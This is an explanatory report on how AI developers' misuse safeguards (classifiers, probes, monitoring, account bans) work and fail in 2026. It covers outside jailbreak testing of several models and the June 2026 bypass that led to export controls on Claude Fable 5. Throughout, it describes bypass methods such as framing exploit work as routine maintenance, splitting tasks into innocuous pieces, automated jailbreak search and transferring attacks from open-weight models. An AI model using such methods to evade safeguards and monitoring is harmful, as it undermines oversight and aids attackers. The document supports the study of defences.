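A classifier of this type typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks requests that score above a decision threshold, which the developer sets. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin.

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier can catch nearly all of them and still block mostly harmless requests. In an invented example, a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It therefore stops 99 harmful requests but also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful.

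Suppose the developer now raises the threshold, so that the classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests but catches only 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The model then answers about 40,000 more harmless requests and nine more harmful ones. Whether this is a good trade depends mainly on how much damage those nine could do. That damage grows with the model's abilities, which is why Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1.

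The 50,000 mistakes would mostly affect defenders. A security engineer might see several a day, while someone planning a holiday would probably never see one. The developer also could not treat one block as proof of bad intent, because if it banned every account with a blocked request, nearly all the people it banned would be innocent.

A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%, and Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research.

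The same improvement would reduce the 50,000 mistakes in the example to about 7,500. But Anthropic had a lot of room to improve because it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and a question about a blood test is fairly easy to tell from virology research. Cybersecurity has fewer distinctions that easy. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Opus 5's.

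### When several layers miss the same request

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, so that getting past one layer makes a request no more likely to get past the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. But if a disguise that works against one layer also works against the others, more get through. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same 10% of requests, and two of the layers add nothing.

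The 10% figure is an average over all harmful requests, so a determined attacker can exceed it by finding a disguise that works and using it every time.

OpenAI's figures suggest that, in practice, different checks often miss the same cases. Its monitoring system caught 74.9% of the cyber test cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's answer. If those errors were independent, the two checks together would catch about 95%. The overall figure is 80.6%, barely better than checking the answer alone. OpenAI does not define the overall figure, but it probably counts a case as caught if either check fired, since it is higher than both of the others. Some overlap is expected because the same system does both checks.

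Developers try to make the layers' errors more independent. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A probe also helps because it reads the model's activations, which may still be recognisable when a disguised request gets past a text classifier.

The multiplication also applies only to layers that examine every request. Fable 5's larger classifier receives only what the probe passes on. If the probe missed 10% of harmful requests and the classifier missed 10% of those it received, the pair would catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is less than either would catch alone. The first stage therefore has to flag requests very broadly. The probe in Fable 5.1 passes on whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI sends a message to the safety reasoner if any of its topic classifiers fires.

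Longer attacks give the safeguards more chances to block them. If a disguise works 90% of the time and an attack takes 50 steps, the chance of completing all 50 without a block is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This supports OpenAI's view that narrow jailbreaks matter less. However, the calculation assumes that one block ends the attack, whereas a real attacker can retry until the developer closes the account. It also assumes that the steps are independent, but a good universal jailbreak works at nearly every step.

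### Bypasses that make harmful work look legitimate

Refusal training and classifiers both screen requests by their content, so they are weakest on dual-use work such as searching ParcelBox's code for flaws. The technique that led to the export controls in June exploited this weakness.

One countermeasure is a wider safety margin, which blocks ambiguous work along with harmful work and so hinders defenders. Another is to allow the search for flaws but block the writing of exploits, as Anthropic now does for source code. An attacker may still leave with a list of flaws and exploit them by other means. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but agrees with the long-held view among security researchers that defenders gain more from finding flaws than attackers do.

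Attackers can also claim to have permission, as both operators that Anthropic caught in 2025 did. This mainly defeats refusal training, because the model cannot check the claim. Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Fable's classifiers should be less vulnerable, because Anthropic wants them to block high-risk work whoever is asking.

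The countermeasure is to check identity outside the conversation, before the work starts. This is slow, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is difficult to do for large numbers of people. Applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, and legitimate organisations have dishonest employees. Small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, so they can lose access to tools they need for their own defence. Even a perfect identity check would not prevent a genuine security professional from misusing the model.

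Splitting a task is a harder problem, because someone who wants an attack tool can ask for small pieces that all have ordinary uses and assemble them elsewhere. Even a classifier that judged each request correctly would let all of them through. Some testers of Fable 5.1 made progress this way, though they needed a second, less capable model to turn the pieces into an attack.

Developers respond by examining more of the user's activity at once. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect an attack as the pieces accumulate. Stored records let the developer look across conversations, and OpenAI may send an account for closer review if its user repeatedly tries to chain exploits.

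This gives users less privacy, which is what the businesses with zero retention objected to. A reviewer may also notice the pattern only after the attacker has the pieces. Honest research can produce a similar pattern, and an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts. If the attacker uses several companies' models, no single developer has the full record.

### Bypasses that exploit gaps in training

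Classifiers learn from examples, so they can miss harmful content in forms the examples did not include. The Frontier Model Forum mentions obfuscated code and indirect references to attack techniques, and says probes may struggle with new or complicated cases.

Checking the model's answers helps because an attacker can disguise the request freely but still needs a usable answer. Developers can also add the unusual forms to the training data, as Anthropic did with the output of its automated attackers. They have to keep doing this because new forms appear and a probe typically needs retraining for each model version. Retraining can also increase false alarms, as it did when Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique reported in June.

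An attacker can use a program to search for forms of a request that work. The program tries many variations, records which ones the system blocks and concentrates on those that get furthest. A classifier with a fixed threshold is vulnerable to this because every answer and every block helps the program locate the threshold.

Developers therefore run the same search themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10% using the jailbreak, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. That last result covers only this jailbreak, and government testers found others.

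Anthropic built an automated attacker that runs for up to 400 turns and can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. The developer needs computing power for such searches and has to repeat them when the model or its safeguards change.

Limiting the number of attempts helps too. If a system let through 0.1% of attempts at random, someone would have a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but only a 2% chance in 20. But outside researchers also need many attempts, and a developer that quickly closes accounts will shut out people who would have reported what they found. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a "coarse tool".

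Attackers can get around some of these limits with techniques that transfer between models. An attacker can develop a technique on an open-weight model running on their own hardware, where no developer is monitoring, and then try it on a protected model. The protected model's developer will have few failed attempts in its records, which makes account review less effective.

Model-specific safeguards make bypasses harder to transfer. Activation patterns differ between models, so a disguise that gets past one model's probe may fail against another's. OpenAI trains separate activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, which adds work for each model it releases. Changing the safeguards also forces attackers to redo some of their work. One outside team needed five days to adapt a technique from an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards to the launch version.

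Companies can also warn each other about bypass techniques that work across different models. The Frontier Model Forum supports trusted channels for sharing information about misuse, but says they are hard to build and must comply with the law and protect users' privacy and commercial secrets.

### Stolen and resold access

The identity layer fails when someone steals or buys a verified defender's login, because the developer has not checked the person now using the account. That person gets looser safeguards without needing a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members of its programme to switch on extra account security to keep its most cyber-capable models, and it returns those who don't to ordinary access. It is also taking steps to restrict access in high-risk countries. The extra security is a small inconvenience for members, but the country restrictions can exclude honest defenders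 because of where they live.

Account security does little to stop a member from willingly sharing or selling access. To catch this, the developer has to keep monitoring people it has already approved, which lets it see their work. That work is often sensitive because it can include unpatched flaws in their employers' or customers' systems.

Customers with ordinary access can also share it with others. A company that builds a product on GPT-5.6 may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. If one customer is an attacker, closing the account cuts off all the others. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person. But companies do not have to use the identifiers, and a dishonest reseller could supply false ones.

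## What outside testers found in the models of 2026

Developers' own tests of their safeguards miss attacks the developers have not thought of. In 2026 a government institute, a non-profit and several private companies also tested the safeguards. In one test an attacker got past a model's safeguards in 15 minutes, while thousands of hours of work on another model produced no universal jailbreak.

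### OpenAI's models from April to September

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI gave UK AISI a version close to the one it planned to launch, and another that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts on its own.

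OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version blocked its jailbreak before GPT-5.5 went on sale, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from the work of other outside testers it had hired or invited.

OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 much more information. Four private red-teaming organisations had access for over a month, starting on June 3. OpenAI gave them a test connection that behaved like the product but also displayed the classifiers' verdicts and the safety reasoner's reasoning. The company says it mitigated all their findings before the general release on July 9. A limited preview had already begun on June 26, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

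UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

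These are the most worrying results of the year, because GPT-5.6 Sol is good at hacking and OpenAI considered its safeguards the strongest it had built. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than most real ones and had no active defences. UK AISI's experts also seem to have found better jailbreaks in hours than OpenAI's huge automated search did. The safeguards mostly blocked the best jailbreak from that search. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, an outside commentary, guesses that the layered design is robust in practice for now. That can be right only if real attackers lack either the institute's skill or its knowledge of the safeguards.

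GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tested the model and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI measured that ability with ExploitBench, in which the model has to turn known browser flaws into exploits.

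OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which outsiders normally cannot. UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of the two previous models, but OpenAI does not mention a round by AISI in its account of this red-teaming, and by October 26 AISI had not announced a test of Astra's misuse safeguards on its blog.

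Astra's refusal training also improved. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of tests, because OpenAI says it generated a fixed set of prompts by attacking its earlier models, which naturally do worse on them. It made half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training, to see whether Astra's resistance carried over to new attacks.

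In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that required producing a proof-of-concept exploit. With the looser safeguards for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. An attacker who bypassed the ordinary safeguards could gain much of that difference.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, three weeks after its release. This does not rule out narrower techniques, including the one that led to the export controls. Headlines often don't specify whether a jailbreak is universal, so Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) and Anthropic's statement can both be accurate.

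The best independent support for Anthropic's claim came in July, when FAR.AI ran the same attacks against Fable 5 and three competitors.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tried them in five domains: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons.

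Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI filtered them. Each attack first faced eight harmful requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it faced 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on half, it faced the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results for the week of July 13:

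| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX's AI division) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The lower bound for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone at $24. The announcement overstates the full results when it describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, and even the expert-designed attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology.

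An automated grader judged the answers. FAR.AI compared its results with human judgements of 600 answers and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. For cyber requests, it counted no failed attacks as successes in 92 cases and missed 11.4% of successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely too low than too high. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a plausible-looking exploit that fails to run could still count as a success.

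FAR.AI argues that developers could fix every weakness it found with defences that competitors already use. This is credible for the attacks it tried, because two models resisted all of them. But FAR.AI mainly used known techniques, so it was very unlikely to find a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. It also attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and competitors may not be able to copy that work quickly.

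The results cover four models as they stood in July and don't show how well later models, such as Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2, would do.

### An old jailbreak on a new open model

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but with any of three attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of them in every domain tested, including cyberattacks. It also kept nearly all its ability at biology, chemistry and programming.

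The attacks took 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The test shows that a model's responses to direct requests reveal little about its resistance to jailbreaks.

A jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an attacker less help than a jailbroken Sol or Fable 5 would. CAISI estimated in April that its general abilities were about eight months behind the best models. UK AISI found its hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But this jailbreak will keep working on copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard.

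### Why hours, dollars and success rates don't convert

GPT-5.5's safeguards look weak or strong depending on the test. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, while FAR.AI later ran all 1,500 of its attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so its fixes may explain some of the difference. The methods also differ, as FAR.AI's attacks are fixed in advance, whereas UK AISI's experts could study each failure and change their approach.

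The number of expert hours it takes to develop an attack depends heavily on who the experts are and what they can see. OpenAI's private testers had worked on several of its launches and developed their own techniques, and UK AISI had been testing safeguards since 2024. A newcomer would probably need much longer than six hours. But if the jailbreak then circulates, as the one for DeepSeek did, others can use it without repeating that work.

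FAR.AI's dollar figures measure what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would pay the developer for access to the model while searching for a jailbreak. They leave out the cost of building the toolkit, and they depend on the developer's prices. If the same share of attacks works on two models but one costs ten times as much per request, its dollar figure would be ten times as high, although its safeguards are no better.

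In the table, about one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini was about 3.5 times as hard to jailbreak by that count. Jailbreaking it cost 4.8 times as much. The rest of the difference presumably comes from prices, the length of the answers and FAR.AI's correction for nearly identical jailbreaks. FAR.AI says that other ways of calculating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking, and it presents the figures as a comparison between models, not as market prices.

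Success rates do not measure how long an attack took to develop. All three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded almost every time, although one took ten times as long to develop as another. Results also depend on the threshold the tester chooses. FAR.AI does not count an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests as universal, although an attacker who can retry would probably succeed on more than 60%.

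Testers also disagree about what counts as success. FAR.AI looks for detailed, relevant answers, while OpenAI has increasingly required a jailbroken model to complete hacking tasks. The second standard is closer to real harm, because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. FAR.AI cites research suggesting that this loss disappears as models improve. Consistent with this, the jailbreak in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 barely reduced the model's ability.

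For most purposes, expert hours are the most informative of the three measures when a model is well defended, and dollar figures are when it is poorly defended. A bypass that took a government red team six hours is some evidence of what a capable state or criminal group could do. Almost anyone with a suitable tool could carry out one that cost $58.

### What "none found" means

A short test that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. If a team found universal jailbreaks at random times, on average one every six hours, it would still find none in 37% of six-hour tests and about 2% of 24-hour tests.

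The same reasoning gives a rough lower limit on the average time needed to find a jailbreak when a long test finds none. If a team searches for 3,000 hours and finds nothing, one can be 95% confident that the average is more than 1,000 hours, a third of the time spent. By this measure, Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing would mean that jailbreaks take far longer to find in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

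However, this treats all hours as equally productive. If 300 people spend ten hours each, many will try the same obvious ideas. A small team that works for months may get much further in the same total number of hours. UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 came from people who could see the classifiers' verdicts. Unless Fable 5's testers had similar skill and access, the two results are hard to compare.

FAR.AI's results have a similar limit. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal on Fable 5 or Sol, so probably fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations of techniques are. But there are more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million would still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, many of them near-copies of one another.

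Expertise mattered more than the number of attempts. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-designed ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert also found nothing on Fable 5 and Sol with 500 attacks, which is reassuring. However, FAR.AI did not let the expert concentrate on the most promising approaches, because it wanted to cover all the main attack types evenly.

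FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. UK AISI published research in February 2026 on an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. UK AISI repeatedly broke Sol's safeguards before launch, while FAR.AI found nothing the following week. This difference suggests that such omissions matter, although OpenAI had mitigated the reported jailbreaks by the time of FAR.AI's finding.

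The meaning of "none" for Astra also depends on OpenAI's criteria. A technique that unlocked some forbidden help but made the model much worse at building exploits would not have counted. These criteria sensibly focus on dangerous jailbreaks, but they make the result hard to compare with the earlier tests, in which OpenAI began by checking only whether an attack produced forbidden answers to several requests.

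### Whether a fix works

When OpenAI says it has mitigated a jailbreak, it means at least that it has repeated the reported attack and the safeguards now stop it. This is useful because it removes a working technique, but a classifier that recognises one version of an attack may still miss others that exploit the same weakness.

During testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved the system in response to UK AISI's reports, and each time the institute found another universal jailbreak. It is unclear from the published account whether the later jailbreaks resembled the earlier ones, but UK AISI expected more testing to find "similar jailbreaks", which suggests that at least some of the underlying weaknesses remained.

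A better test is to vary the reported attack, as OpenAI did for Astra. It replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on known attacks and searched for new methods. Neither the replays nor the variations produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, which is evidence that OpenAI had blocked more than the exact versions it knew about. The search for new methods still succeeded, so the variations had not covered every attack.

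Ideally, the people who found the jailbreak would try to break the fix, because they know why the original attack worked and how they would change it next. They also need to test the version that customers will get. UK AISI was willing to test the fix for GPT-5.5 but had the wrong configuration. Even a successful check would have had limits, because a developer can change its safeguards the next day.

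The time before launch also limits outside testing. If a developer allows a week for the final round and the testers find flaws that need fixing, it must either delay the release or ship fixes that no outsider has tested. OpenAI gave its private testers more than a month with GPT-5.6 and continued testing after the launch. Testing after launch avoids a long delay, but customers and attackers have the model while the testing continues.

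Even a successful fix may not last into the next model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to a jailbreak already public for its predecessor. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. OpenAI now retests old jailbreaks on new models to catch such cases, though attackers can also retest them.

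Closing a whole class of jailbreaks can also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found this pattern when it tested biology safeguards. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that should be refused, up from 66.2% for Sol's, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. A developer that reports only how many attacks it stopped leaves out the effect on harmless requests.

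### What testers can and cannot see

OpenAI's testers could often see which safeguard had blocked an answer and how close the attempt had come to getting through, while an ordinary ChatGPT user sees only that the answer was blocked. OpenAI argues that this information lets testers find weak points far more systematically, so an outsider would need more hours than they do. This is a good argument, but nobody has published a comparison in which two equally skilled teams attack the same model, one with the extra information and one without it.

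Testers also face limits that attackers don't. A test ends after a few weeks, and its scope may rule out using stolen accounts or combining several companies' models. Thousands of people can attack a public model for as long as it is available. The testers' advantages probably matter more in the first weeks after a launch, and the attackers' advantages more after that.

Readers of the published results see much less than either group. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on GPT-5.6's safeguards internal because some of the details could help attackers. FAR.AI also redacted its public report, but it sent the full version to the companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, developers and established security researchers. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent most readers from judging whether two testers found the same weakness or whether a fix addressed it.

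### Monitoring and account bans

Developers point out that other safeguards still apply after a model gives a forbidden answer. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk levels and can restrict or ban them. On Astra, it can also switch accounts it considers risky to a stricter mode, in which the model refuses most dual-use cyber work and monitoring covers more of the account's activity. A test that stops at a successful jailbreak doesn't measure these safeguards, and the testers presumably had no reason to fear a ban.

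These measures may be most effective before a bypass succeeds. An attacker who is still developing a jailbreak will trigger the safeguards many times, and each block gives the developer a reason to look at the account. A real attacker might lose several accounts during the six hours of work that UK AISI's experts did without that risk.

The argument is weaker once the jailbreak exists, because an attacker who copies it skips the conspicuous work of developing it. If the technique also hides the harmful work from the monitoring system, the account may never reach the level that triggers a review. A ban comes too late if the attacker already has the exploit or, as in the extortion campaign Anthropic reported in August 2025, the victims' data.

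None of these tests measured how long an attacker with a working jailbreak would keep an account, or how much damage the attacker could do in that time. Measuring both would be the fairest test of the developers' argument. That argument does not apply to open-weight models, since someone who runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro on their own computers has no account to lose.

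## The reported bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Within days of Claude Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass its safeguards. The bypass was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, which thousands of hours of testing had failed to produce, but it led to the model's withdrawal. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

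### Distrust before the release

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in conflict for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work, according to *The week that changed AI*, Fortune's reconstruction of the episode (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

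Relations improved in April, when Anthropic coordinated the limited release of Mythos Preview with US security agencies, but worsened again over who could use the model. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over foreign access to Mythos, while a source close to the company says Anthropic revoked the access without being threatened. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

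Officials had probably also seen what Mythos could do to their own networks. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours during an authorised test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). In Senator Mark Warner's more dramatic account, the head of the NSA said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Tom's Hardware reports that the journalist who first published the remark later clarified that this was a red-team exercise in which Mythos worked with other tools. This test of Mythos's abilities is not evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

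Anthropic released Fable 5 with the government's knowledge. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the June 9 release date several times and that they did not object. Anthropic goes further and says it had explicit approval.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon would not discuss the tests, so public descriptions of its report come mainly from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. She helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

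In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when openly asked for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. The bypass made restricted work look legitimate and got past both the model's refusals and its classifiers.

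Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written a proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit a vulnerability. Defenders use such code to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but attackers can also build on it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on the model's ability to write such code.

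Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report contained no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Known flaws are a weak test of a model's skill because its training data may include descriptions of them and their patches. Planted flaws avoid this problem but may be easier to spot than real ones. Amazon therefore showed that Fable 5 would do work its safeguards should have blocked, but not how difficult a task the technique could help with.

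### How the finding reached the White House

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Accounts differ on how this came about. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the finding on a scheduled call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report.

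These accounts can all be roughly right if officials asked Amazon for its general view of the model and Jassy gave it over several calls. Nolan (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether Amazon looked for a bypass because the government asked it to.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon also called, and a source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). These companies may have had no bypasses of their own to report, since Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

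When Anthropic first saw the finding is also uncertain. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, but three days earlier Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, had found it unclear when Amazon first made contact. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Moussouris's post suggests that she received her copy before the order, but Axios reports that she became involved after the shutdown.

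If Amazon began testing on the day of the release, Anthropic knew about the finding for at most two days before the government heard of it. By comparison, CERT/CC gives software vendors 45 days before it discloses a vulnerability to the public, though telling a government privately is a smaller step than publishing. The industry had no agreed rule for this situation, so neither Amazon nor Anthropic had broken one.

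### Friday, June 12

By Friday morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross were discussing Fable 5 with other officials. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

Officials spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than one that removed all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

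A senior White House official called the order a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said nobody begged or even asked. According to this person, the government phoned at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat.

The times fit parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, and the order arrived at 5:21 pm, so there was time for hours of talks even if they began with an ultimatum. One official's claim that the talks started early on Friday is harder to reconcile with the account of the person close to Anthropic, who says the government first asked for Amodei around noon.

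The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as well as sending it abroad. Anthropic therefore needed the government's approval before it let any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Trump approved the decision.

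Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it last replied at 9:57 pm and was unavailable by 9:59. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

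### Nineteen days offline

Calls continued over the weekend. Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were due to meet the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

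Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) calls this the first time the White House had forced a company to withdraw a model from the public. Foreign customers also lost the model, though they had no part in the dispute. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for AI that a foreign government could not switch off. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, so the order mostly cut off people in friendly countries and, because of how Anthropic had to comply, Americans.

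On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the underlying model, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The earlier dispute over foreign access is also a better explanation than Amazon's bypass alone for why the order covered Mythos 5 at all.

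Suspicions about Chinese access may also have contributed. A person cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. In Nolan's account of this report, the government suspected that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. That would be far more serious, but it does not appear in Albergotti's article as updated on June 13. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If Chinese access was a motive, no change to Fable 5's classifiers could have addressed it.

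### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his argument. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Amodei declined, it "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks said the administration would lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

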